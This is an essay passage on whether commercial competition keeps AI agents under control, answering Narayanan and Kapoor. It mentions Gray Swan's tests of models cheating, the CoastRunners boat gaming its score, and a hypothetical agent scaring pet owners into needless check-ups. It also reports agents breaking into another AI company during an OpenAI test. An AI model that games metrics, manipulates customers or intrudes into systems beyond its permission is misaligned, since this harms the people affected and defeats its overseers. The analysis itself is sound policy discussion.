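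Narayanan and Kapoor list industries that raced to the bottom on safety, among them steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and say the races ended when regulation made companies bear the costs. They also admit that social media turned out differently from cars. After a crash, people know within hours whose car it was, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do.

Their reply works best where the operator suffers from the agent's mistakes. If the veterinary practice's agent keeps ordering the wrong vaccine, the practice will tighten its limits or switch to another product. Gray Swan's results also fit this, since the model that cheated least, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also one of the most capable on the market.

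But a loosely controlled system can look reliable to the person paying for it. The CoastRunners boat outscored human players by ignoring the race. An agent that frightened pet owners into unnecessary check-ups would raise the practice's income, and the owners might never find out. Competition rewards loose limits in cases like this, and more reliable technology would make the problem worse.

How quickly people hand over important work also affects the argument, because regulators need time to react. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI for tasks where mistakes are serious. Since then, millions of people have set up Muse accounts, though the number of accounts shows little about how much their owners let the agent do. The 2025 guide warns against reading too much into figures like this. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its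 users used one on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. A general who fears that an enemy's drones will fire first has a stronger reason than a shop does to remove the approval step, and won't lose customers by doing so.

Even a company with a commercial incentive to restrain its systems may recognise the harm too late. OpenAI had good business reasons not to let its agents break into another AI company, but its staff misjudged the first alert and let the test continue.
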